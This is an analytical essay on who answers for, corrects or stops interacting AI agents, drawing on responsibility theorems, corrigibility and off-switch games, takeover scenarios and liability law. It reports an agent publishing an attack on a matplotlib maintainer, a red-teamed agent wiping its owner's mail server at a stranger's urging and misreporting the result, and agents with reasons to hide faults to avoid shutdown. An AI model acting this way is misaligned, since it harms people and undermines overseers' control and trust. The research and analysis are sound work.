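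| Who can force cash refunds? | Who can force store credit? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The marketplace | The marketplace | The marketplace is a dictator |
| The payment company | The payment company | The payment company is a dictator |
| Both | Neither | If the result is store credit, both could have prevented it |
| Neither | Both | If the result is cash refunds, both could have prevented it |

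Removing the risk of shared responsibility requires a dictator, meaning an agent that can get whichever result it wants, but even that may not be enough. In the veto example, Congress is a dictator because it can kill any bill or enact it by passing it twice, yet it shares responsibility with the president when it fails to override his veto.

With three or more agents, nobody needs to be a dictator from the start, but one agent must become a dictator along the way. Naumov and Tao call this an "elected dictatorship". In their example, a colonial assembly passes a bill and sends it to either the governor or the king. The governor can return it to the assembly for a final vote or pass it on to the king. Nobody controls the result at the outset, but whoever receives the bill last decides the result alone.

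The theorem does not apply to a secret ballot, because the voters act without seeing one another's choices. Suppose three people vote by majority and all three choose store credit. None of them could have guaranteed a different result, so the ballot avoids shared responsibility, but only because nobody is responsible in Naumov and Tao's sense.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this situation a "responsibility gap". In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition whose rules require a man and a woman in matching colours. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate and turn up in three different colours, so the judges disqualify them. No dancer could have guaranteed a match by choosing a different costume.

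If the dancers choose in turn, the gap closes. If Ann goes first, both men can match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann goes last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible. But putting choices in order doesn't always close the gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't grant clemency. The board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. By this definition, neither is responsible for the execution.

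Jiang and Naumov also report an earlier result that elected dictatorships are the only procedures without gaps when agents act simultaneously in each round and know what happened in every earlier round. So a ballot can free a group from shared responsibility, but unless it gives one voter the whole decision at some stage, nobody will be responsible for some of its results.

Shops in a large market are like the dancers because they set refund terms without knowing what the others are about to do, and no shop can guarantee cash refunds across the market. On this definition, the shops are not responsible for the rule, but the payment company is responsible if it can end the rule whatever the shops do.

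The requirement that an agent could have prevented an outcome whatever the others did helps identify who controls something, but it is too strict as a test of who should answer for it. Few people would accept that a board that refuses clemency to an innocent prisoner bears no responsibility for his death. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival definition, under which an agent is responsible if its own action guaranteed the outcome. Under that definition, the board is clearly responsible.

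Both papers base their definition on a principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt stated it in 1969 in order to reject it. He imagined a man who commits a crime for his own reasons, unaware that someone would have forced him to if he had hesitated. The man could not have avoided the crime, but he still seems responsible for it. A shopkeeper who insists on store credit because she likes keeping people's money is in a similar position. The store credit rule would remain in place without her, but a consumer authority could fairly ask her to defend her own terms.

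People who share responsibility can also be held accountable. Voters can question both the president and their representatives about a failed bill, and vote against both. Naumov and Tao have shown the drawbacks of having a sole culprit, and they are serious enough that people may prefer to put up with some arguing over blame.

### Can people share out all of the blame?

*The Accountability Horizon* has a more ambitious theorem. It supposes that people want to divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, and it sets out four axioms that any fair division should satisfy:

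| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only agents whose actions affected the outcome get a share |
| Foreseeability bound | No agent's share is larger than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome, given what it did and knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one agent gets more than a trivial share |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

The theorem is about loops in which people and AI agents influence one another. For instance, one agent proposes refund terms, another negotiates with buyers, and the shopkeeper reads the results and adjusts the first agent's settings. The paper measures an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers: how often the agent does things its supervisor would not approve, and how much of what it believes is independent of what the supervisor believes. In the paper's hospital example, an agent that recommends treatments scores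 0.25 on the first and 0.70 on the second, so its autonomy is 0.175.

The paper then argues that an autonomous agent makes the whole loop hard to predict, even for the other agents in it. If every AI agent in the loop has an autonomy of at least 0.8, nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 0.2. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can exceed 0.2. Three agents can therefore take at most 0.6 between them, leaving at least 0.4 that belongs to no one, which breaks the completeness axiom.

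In a loop of n agents, the shares add up to at most n × (1 − autonomy), which is less than 1 whenever autonomy is above 1 − 1/n (about 0.67 for three agents). The paper calls this limit the "Accountability Horizon", but Cobbe and colleagues use that phrase differently, so "the theorem's threshold" is clearer. According to the paper, no audit or oversight board can help above the threshold, and an organisation has to make its agents less autonomous or give up one of the axioms.

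The paper's hospital has an autonomy of 0.175 and its group of traders with eight trading agents has 0.621, both below the threshold. Only an imagined future version of the trading system, with an autonomy of 0.7, passes it, leaving a tenth of the responsibility without an owner. Under the paper's formula, an agent's autonomy cannot exceed the share of its actions that its supervisor would not approve. For a loop of three to pass the threshold, more than two-thirds of each AI agent's actions would have to be ones its supervisor would not approve, and whoever kept such agents running would be accountable for a good deal.

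The axioms can also conflict when there is no AI and no loop. Suppose a man puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger, and the person dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the foreseeability bound makes him at most one-sixth responsible. Nobody else did anything, so nobody is responsible for the other five-sixths. Nearly everyone would call him fully responsible, because he knowingly took a risk with another person's life that he had no right to take. The bound measures how likely the harm was, but it matters more whether the risk was acceptable.

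This example also undermines the paper's reassuring claim that people can always find a fair division below the threshold or where there is no loop. The argument for it depends on the assumption that the probabilities with which each person could foresee the outcome add up to at least 1, but for the man with the revolver they add up to one-sixth.

The proof has a separate problem where it moves from how much an agent knows to how probable the outcome is. An agent can know almost nothing about what the others will do and still be nearly certain of the result. Suppose loops like the shopkeeper's end in store credit 95% of the time, and she knows this. Even if she knows nothing about her agents' reasoning, she can foresee store credit with a probability of 0.95, whereas the theorem would cap that probability at 0.2.

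An earlier proof in the paper's appendix allows for this by limiting what an agent can foresee to the outcome's ordinary frequency plus an amount that depends on the agent's information. The proof for loops leaves out the ordinary frequency. Under that proof, nobody can predict an agent's action with an accuracy above 1 minus its autonomy, or 20% for an autonomy of 0.8. But if the agent has two equally likely options, guessing by coin toss will be right half the time.

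With the frequency put back, the shares may still fall short of 1 for rare outcomes. This would be because the outcome was improbable, as with the revolver, and the threshold would no longer depend only on autonomy and loop size. The paper's tests on 3,000 simulated groups cannot settle this, because they apply the same formulas. The paper acknowledges that they check only whether the model is internally consistent.

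Oddly, the threshold also rises as groups grow, from 0.5 for two agents to 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Ten agents with an autonomy of 0.8 could take up to 0.2 each, or 2 in total, which is more than enough. Adding seven people to the loop of three would therefore solve the problem, whereas Thompson's problem of many hands gets worse as more people join.

The law does not satisfy all four axioms either. Strict liability can make an owner pay for harm that she had little chance of foreseeing, so it violates the foreseeability bound. Joint and several liability can make each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss, so their shares need not add up to 1. The paper cites joint liability as a precedent for the arrangements it says highly autonomous systems will need. It also notes that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole, as in some Confucian thought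 and in the southern African tradition of Ubuntu.

A simpler point still holds without any theorem. If people deserve blame only for what they could foresee, some harm will be nobody's fault. Königs could readily accept that. It doesn't make accountability impossible in Bovens's sense, because a forum can question people without first dividing the blame among them. A consumer authority could ask the shopkeeper why she chose her agents' settings, and order her to change them, without deciding whether she was 20% or 95% responsible for the result.

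### Twenty conditions for having no one to blame

Nguyen and colleagues used 15 papers and 27 of their own interviews to list 20 conditions that they think can leave no one able to answer for an AI system. Some of the conditions concern organisations, such as a supply chain that spreads responsibility over many firms. Others concern the technology, such as a system that acts faster than people can check it. Others concern people's habits, such as shifting blame to a supplier.

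The conditions can reinforce one another. When many firms contribute to a system, faults become harder to trace and each firm can more easily deflect blame. One engineer compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and said AI developers could likewise point out that they were just using someone else's component.

Nguyen and colleagues turned each condition into a question and applied it to OpenClaw, using its public documentation, a security analysis and a report of the matplotlib incident. They found 17 of the 20 conditions. For example, OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, no designated owner and no central switch that could turn off all its agents. The three they did not find were people deferring too readily to the system, people claiming that it is too complex to govern, and pressure to put profit first. They note that these could be present without appearing in their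 sources.

OpenClaw's score of 17 out of 20 sounds worse than it is. A spam filter would also fail three of the questions: whether the actor is a legal person, whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may partly explain the high score. Comparing it with the score of a closely regulated system, such as a medical device, would be more informative, and they suggest this as a next step.

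Many of the conditions could also be changed. One of them, which came up only in the interviews, is that people who build AI often don't know about the standards that apply to them. Training could fix much of that. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale of difficulty. At the easy end, a company can deal with confusion among its own teams by stating clearly who is responsible for what. Conditions in the middle would require new laws or different commercial incentives, and the companies that benefit now may resist these changes.

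In the most extreme cases, Nguyen and colleagues say, accountability is conceptually unachievable because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. That is a reason not to hold the AI system itself accountable, but it doesn't follow that nobody can be. Companies have no feelings either, yet courts fine them and order them to change what they do. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a legislature could make people liable for such a system regardless of fault, or restrict its use.

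### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The matplotlib incident began in February 2026, when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a minor performance improvement to the library (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, turned it down. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

Readers could see the agent but not the person running it. The agent had a name, a blog and an account on X, and described itself as a scientific coding specialist. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked to its post instead of his version of events. Nguyen and colleagues argue that readers had no basis for attributing the attack to anyone other than the agent.

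In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh writes that the operator came forward anonymously after six days, slightly sooner than Nguyen and colleagues report. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

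The operator claimed to have supervised the agent very little, mostly in messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". A file that defined the agent's personality described it as a programming god and included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared. After people reacted angrily to the post, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but kept it running.

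Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence that the agent acted alone is that it worked almost without pause for 59 hours and produced long posts faster than a person could have. But no outsider has the agent's full logs, and the operator has a reason to play down their part.

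On all three accounts, a human could have prevented the attack. Even if the agent acted alone, its operator could have reviewed its posts before it published them, or switched it off. So an operator existed, but nobody had traced them. The incident is also weak evidence about power, since a single blog post gave nobody a lasting hold over Shambaugh.

The case does show how someone can give an explanation and still avoid accountability. The operator described the setup, shared the personality file and gave an apology that Shambaugh thought was half-hearted. Other people could judge all this, but they didn't know who the operator was. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. The agent's account went quiet after he asked the operator to shut it down. On Bovens's definition, the operator mostly provided information rather than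 accountability, because they faced almost no consequences beyond the anger of strangers.

### Who broke the mail server?

Investigators may know everyone involved and still disagree about whom to hold responsible. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, storage and the ability to run commands on a computer, and invited 20 researchers to try to make them misbehave over two weeks. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher, Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, had no authority over Ash, but she emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret and delete the email.

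Ash had no tool for deleting an email. As Natalie kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and Ash checked with her again before going ahead, but it never asked its owner. The reset wiped the mail software on Ash's own machine, which had taken a long time to set up, and Ash lost access to its email. Chris responded, "You broke my toy", and had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox at the email provider, where Chris could read it.

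Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and name five candidates: Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that trained the model. Natalie made the request, and Chris had not set up controls on who could give Ash orders. OpenClaw's developers allowed agents unrestricted use of the computer, and the model complied after repeated pressure. Shapira and colleagues leave the question open and say psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would approach it differently.

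That question is hard because it has several answers, not because it has none. Natalie could have prevented the reset by not approving it, and Chris by limiting what Ash could do or whom it obeyed. Both were responsible by Naumov and Tao's definition. The developers and the model company may share some responsibility too, depending on what they could have anticipated. A laboratory or a court could question all four human parties, and each could change something to make a repeat less likely.

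Another AI agent also judged Ash. The day after the reset, Ash wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the other agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. That agent had the facts partly wrong, since Natalie had given Ash the password herself, and it had no power to arrest anyone. The agent resembled a forum in that it passed judgement, but Ash did not have to explain itself, and Chris, who could have changed how Ash worked, was not involved.

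Tracing responsibility gets harder when one agent's behaviour affects another's. In a different test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that the researcher could edit from outside. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had caused harm, its owner might have searched its settings for a long time before finding the researcher. With enough agents in between, the search could fail, but a person would still have edited the document, whereas the store-credit rule may have no such person behind it.

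## Can people correct or stop an ecosystem that no one runs?

People can end a harmful arrangement without deciding who is to blame for it. A town can close a dangerous road junction even if no driver was at fault. To do something similar with AI, people need a way to change it or switch it off. Most research on this concerns one system with one owner. In an ecosystem, the harm might continue even if every agent would stop when its owner told it to.

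### One agent and one button

Soares and colleagues say a corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also be honest with its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and build only corrigible agents. They thought that failing to produce corrigible agents was reason enough to give up on a project.

These conditions are hard to meet because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on. Soares and colleagues studied this problem using a simple model of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets one reward for its work if they don't press the button, and another for shutting down if they do.

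Suppose the agent expects 10 points for its work and thinks there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. With some effort, which lowers the value of its work to 9, it can cut that chance to 10% by hiding a fault, or raise it to 90% by behaving alarmingly. Its expected scores depend on the reward for shutting down:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide a fault | Behave alarmingly |
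|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is 2, the agent does best by hiding the fault, which gives it 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. If the reward is 20, it does best by alarming its programmers. If shutting down is worth the same as working, the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their conditions. They also doubted that penalties for deception would help, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalties didn't cover.

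Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried making the agent uncertain about its goal. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off:

| Robot's choice | Result if she would switch it off | Result if she would allow the action |
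|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | Value of the action | Value of the action |
| Propose and wait | 0 | Value of the action |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If she knows whether the action would help or hurt her, waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average, because she stops the robot when the action would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses what is better for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

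The result depends on the human choosing well. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Both models have one agent, one person or team with the right to correct it, and a switch that everyone knows about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, in the most extreme case, the human in their model could represent the human race, and the robot all AI systems together. But they leave the effects of adding even a second human to future work, and the human race has no single set of preferences and no agreed way to press a switch.

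Later research has relaxed other assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a version of the game in which the players may see only part of the situation and extends it over many steps, but there is still only one assistant and one human. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down. In specified circumstances, its agents should obey such requests and not try to prevent them. They may encourage people to shut them down, since that could be desirable if their actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Somebody still has to make the request, and the agent can shut down only itself.

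### Ten working switches

Suppose ten firms each run an agent that floods the same suppliers with requests for quotes. Every agent stops as soon as its owner tells it to. Each agent earns its owner 4 by sometimes finding a bargain, but it also slows the suppliers down, which costs each of the ten firms 1. If all ten agents run, each firm gets 4 − 10 = −6. If all ten stop, each firm gets 0. A firm that stops alone still bears the cost of the other nine agents, so it gets −9.

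| Other firms running an agent | This firm's result if it runs one | This firm's result if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −6 | −9 |
| 5 | −2 | −5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

A firm loses 3 by stopping its agent, whatever the other firms do. All ten therefore keep their agents running, although each would be 6 better off if all ten stopped. Every firm has a working off switch, but none uses it. Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain this, because no firm is leaving it to another to stop. A firm that felt fully responsible and stopped would lose 3 and save the others 1 each, but the other nine agents would still slow the suppliers down.

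If one company owned all ten agents, running them would cost it 60 in total, so it would switch them all off. The agents and their switches would be the same, but one owner would bear all the costs.

A partial agreement would be fragile. If five firms stopped together, each would get −5, slightly better than −6. The five that kept going would get −1 each, and any firm in the agreement could improve its result from −5 to −2 by leaving. A charge of more than 3 for running an agent would solve the problem, but somebody would need the authority to impose it on all ten.

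The example may be too pessimistic, because each firm chooses only once. If the firms chose every month, they could agree to stop, and to restart permanently if anyone cheated. A firm that cheated would gain 3 in the first month and lose 6 in every later month. The agreement could hold if firms cared about each month at least a third as much as the month before. They would also have to notice the cheating, which might be possible among ten firms but probably not among ten thousand.

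Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources quotes Tiberio Caetano of the Gradient Institute as saying, "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." The institute's report on groups of agents describes failures that tests of single agents miss, such as shared blind spots and one unreliable agent derailing a complex process. The department later commissioned a study of agents that interact across organisations, because it says these interactions create risks that no single organisation can fully see, control or manage. In the ten-firm example, however, the firms could not stop even though they could see everything.

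### Whose orders count?

Even a single agent may have to obey several parties. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user, whose interests may conflict. Deciding whose interests come first is partly a political choice, so engineers can't settle it by improving the agent.

Suppose a marketplace orders every agent on its site to stop asking for cash refunds. The marketplace may call this a correction, but a buyer would see it as sabotage. An agent that obeys is corrigible to the marketplace but fails any buyer who wants a cash refund. The off-switch game's argument for deferring also fails here, because an agent has a reason to wait for someone's decision only if that person's choices are a good guide to what its user wants.

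*Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. Submissive agents would be easier to stop in an emergency but easier to hijack. Ash, the agent that reset its owner's email at a stranger's request, was too submissive. If agents obeyed anyone who claimed to act for the public, a fraudster could shut down a competitor's agents as easily as a consumer authority could end the store-credit rule.

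An agent can also outlive the only person entitled to correct it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Even if the agent is perfectly corrigible, it might never stop, because nobody is left to give the order. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

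This would give somebody the authority to stop the agent, but software is harder to hold than a ship because it might have copies on servers in several countries. The agent would have to pay for those servers, which could help a court, because the companies that rent them out could cut it off once they knew which customer it was.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Some processes continue even if any one participant drops out. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

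Critch's main example is a "production web" of automated companies. Businesses adopt software that manages staff better and faster than people do, and those that don't adopt it become less competitive. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they need nothing from companies outside the web. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but the companies eventually use up resources such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

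He tells the story in several versions to show that the details hardly matter. In one, companies automate management before engineering, and in another they automate engineering first. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so stricter countries give way or decline. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

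Competition keeps this process going much as it keeps the ten agents running. Removing one company would leave its customers to the others. Critch does not treat the process as an agent, and says that thinking about it complements thinking about particular companies. People can give AI systems better goals and also reduce the pressure to compete. In a comment, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, suggests looking at a market's structure, including its regulation and whether it has monopolies or unions, instead of only at what particular firms do.

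An obvious objection is that companies have owners, who need food and water too. AI managers that served their shareholders well would work as hard to secure water as to secure steel. A possible reply is that each board would tell its AI managers to stop consulting it, because consultation slows the company down, while wishing that other boards would not do the same. This is the ten-firm problem again, and owners could plausibly lose much of their control through it. It is less clear that they would still fail to reach an agreement if their survival were at stake. Critch's stories therefore give more support to the claim that stopping one company may achieve little than to the claim that nobody could stop them all.

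He also notes that persuading a whole group not to go to a restaurant can be easier than persuading one member. The ten firms are in a similar position, because each firm would refuse to stop alone but would gain if they all stopped together.

### When institutions stop needing people

People can already correct large systems that nobody fully controls. Workers strike, customers boycott, and soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. These actions work because the systems need workers, customers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need little by little, without any AI system seizing power.

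They begin with the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money is why companies mostly make what people want. If AI does the work instead, people no longer get that money from wages. Companies that insist on close human supervision may lose to competitors that don't.

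States depend on people for taxes, and they need officials and soldiers to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, which can be less responsive to its citizens. AI could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might have disobeyed, and help a government predict and stop protests.

Culture has always needed people to spread it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the communities it ruined. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily imitate it. The harm was small, but the example shows how a pattern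 of AI behaviour can spread without anyone planning it.

Losses in one of these areas can make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. A well-meant remedy may also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but the state no longer depends on them, even though they now depend on it for their income.

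In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The researchers suggest measuring human influence, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes. They also propose limits on what AI may own or decide, but expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs, the stronger the reason to evade it, and countries that adopt strict limits may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole system of people and AI responsive to human values, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

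This argument is mainly about incentives, and its best statistic can support either side. Labour's share of GDP stayed stable through a century of automation, which is some reason to expect it to do so again. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI may take over nearly all mental work. In a simplified model they present, wages rise as AI spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If that is right, high wages today are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

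### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly react. He points out that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier displaced workers did.

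He also doubts that events would go the same way everywhere. The EU has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control of its companies. Some countries might therefore avoid losses that others suffer, and their example could help people elsewhere resist.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised opposition. But resistance can fail, and he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes also lose their force once employers can manage without the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while companies and governments still need the people who resist. The differences between countries are a good reason to doubt a single worldwide outcome, but countries that restrict AI could still lose ground to those that don't, as in Critch's third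 version.

Part of Jedlička's own argument makes correction look harder. He expects that workers, suppliers and other businesses whose income depends on AI could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc to defend it. He also discusses lock-in, where early choices become hard to reverse. For example, Britain's Parliament could settle a dispute between railways over track width with the Gauge Act of 1846, but changing the width later would have meant replacing a great deal of track and many trains.

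In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will adapt much more slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. If the comparison holds, AI will spread slowly, and people will have more time to notice a harmful pattern and change it while they still can. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects control to vanish within months, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is already gradual. Electricity took decades to spread, yet hospitals now cannot do without it.

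### What would it cost to cut off access?

The suppliers of models and computing power could still block much of what agents do, which is the best practical reason to think that people could stop an AI ecosystem. The disruption from stopping it would depend on how much people relied on it by then.

Suppose a hospital starts using agents to order drugs, check doses and schedule operations. In the first year, the staff still remember how to do this work themselves, so losing the agents would mean a difficult week. Ten years later, the hospital has stopped training people for the work and its suppliers' agents may no longer take orders by phone, so cutting off access could kill patients. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills even before AI can replace them, which would make shutdown more harmful sooner than the technology alone would suggest.

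The more damage a shutdown would do, the less believable the threat to use it becomes, even if the switch still works. A government might order a cloud company to cut off harmful trading agents if the company could restore them in an hour, but not if the shutdown would also stop wages and food deliveries. The company also has reasons to hesitate, since it would lose income and might face lawsuits.

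Customers can also move to another supplier. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they don't want society to rely only on aligning models or restricting access to them. If a hospital can easily replace its model, losing one supplier does little damage, but cutting off that supplier is also a poor way to stop the hospital from using AI. Cutting off access works when the hospital can't replace the model, but it harms patients.

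People can reduce this harm by correcting agents more selectively. Soares and colleagues call shutdown a brute form of correction. A developer could instead retrain a model or restore an earlier version, and a cloud company could suspend one service while leaving the others running. Even a brief pause can help, as it did when the futures exchange in Chicago stopped trading for five seconds during the Flash Crash. A pause gives people time to think, but it does not by itself change their incentives. If the ten firms paused their agents for a day, they would all still have the same reason to restart them the next morning.

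Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. A hospital could prepare by switching off its agents for a few hours every month to see whether staff can manage without them. This would cost money and might put it at a disadvantage against hospitals that skip the exercise. Hospitals may therefore need a common rule requiring it, for the same reason that the ten firms need one.

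### Is a monoculture easier to correct?

If thousands of shops use agents built on the same hosted model, one developer can change all the agents in a day. If the agents ran on fifty models from fifty developers, somebody would have to persuade every developer, and those that refused might win customers from the rest. A monoculture is therefore easier to correct if the developer knows what is wrong, wants to fix it and can test the change.

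A bad correction would spread just as quickly. When several models are in use, people can compare them, notice that one is behaving oddly, and switch to another. In a monoculture, a faulty update could lead every shop's agent to reject honest refund claims on the same morning. Shutting down the model would stop the harm, but also everything else the agents do. A developer could limit the damage by updating a few shops first, but some failures appear only once most agents have changed.

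A convention may also persist after the developer changes the model. In the naming experiments by Ashery and colleagues, agents relied on a record of their recent interactions, so a new model with the same records might keep using the same letter. Shopping agents could similarly find store credit terms in old contracts and the marketplace's standard forms, so the developer might have to persuade shops and the marketplace to change those documents too.

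A monoculture that one developer can correct also has a power holder, because that developer can direct what the agents do. Buyers who want cash refunds would know whom to ask, but the developer could refuse or use the same control to impose terms that suit it better. If the shops each ran their own copy of an open-weight model, they would all have its faults, and no single party could correct them all.

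## How can the law assign liability without a single culprit?

A court can make someone pay for a harm even if no one could have corrected the system that caused it. Long before AI, judges handled harms with no obvious culprit in cases about flooded mines, salt water and prescription drugs. Some of the rules they developed could apply to interacting AI agents, although most still require a defendant with a particular connection to the harm.

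### Rules that don't need a traced wrongdoer

Under strict liability, a person who keeps something dangerous, or sells a defective product, must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old mine shafts he did not know about and flooded his neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords made him pay. A court could apply the same rule to a company that runs AI agents capable of breaking into computers, if it considered running them dangerous enough.

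Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened valves in a dry dock, and the ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock. The government, as his employer, had to pay because sailors' coming and going was part of running the ship. The rule is harder to apply to an AI agent, which is neither an employee nor a person who can commit a legal wrong. *Operational Agency* adds that in copyright law, vicarious liability requires the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct, which the user of a very independent agent may lack.

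Courts can often reach the same result more simply. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal thought the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it held the airline liable for carelessly misinforming the customer. A shop would probably also be liable if its agent misstated its refund terms.

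When several wrongdoers cause a single harm that can't be divided among them, joint and several liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any of them. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), salt water from two companies' pipelines killed the fish in a man's lake. The companies had not acted together, but the Texas Supreme Court let him seek the full loss from either. The rule suits cases where AI agents from different firms cause damage by interacting, as long as the law holds each firm liable for something it did.

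Market-share liability helps victims who know which product harmed them but not which company made it. Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't show which had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), holding companies that sold DES for use in pregnancy liable even if they could prove that their pills had not harmed the woman suing.

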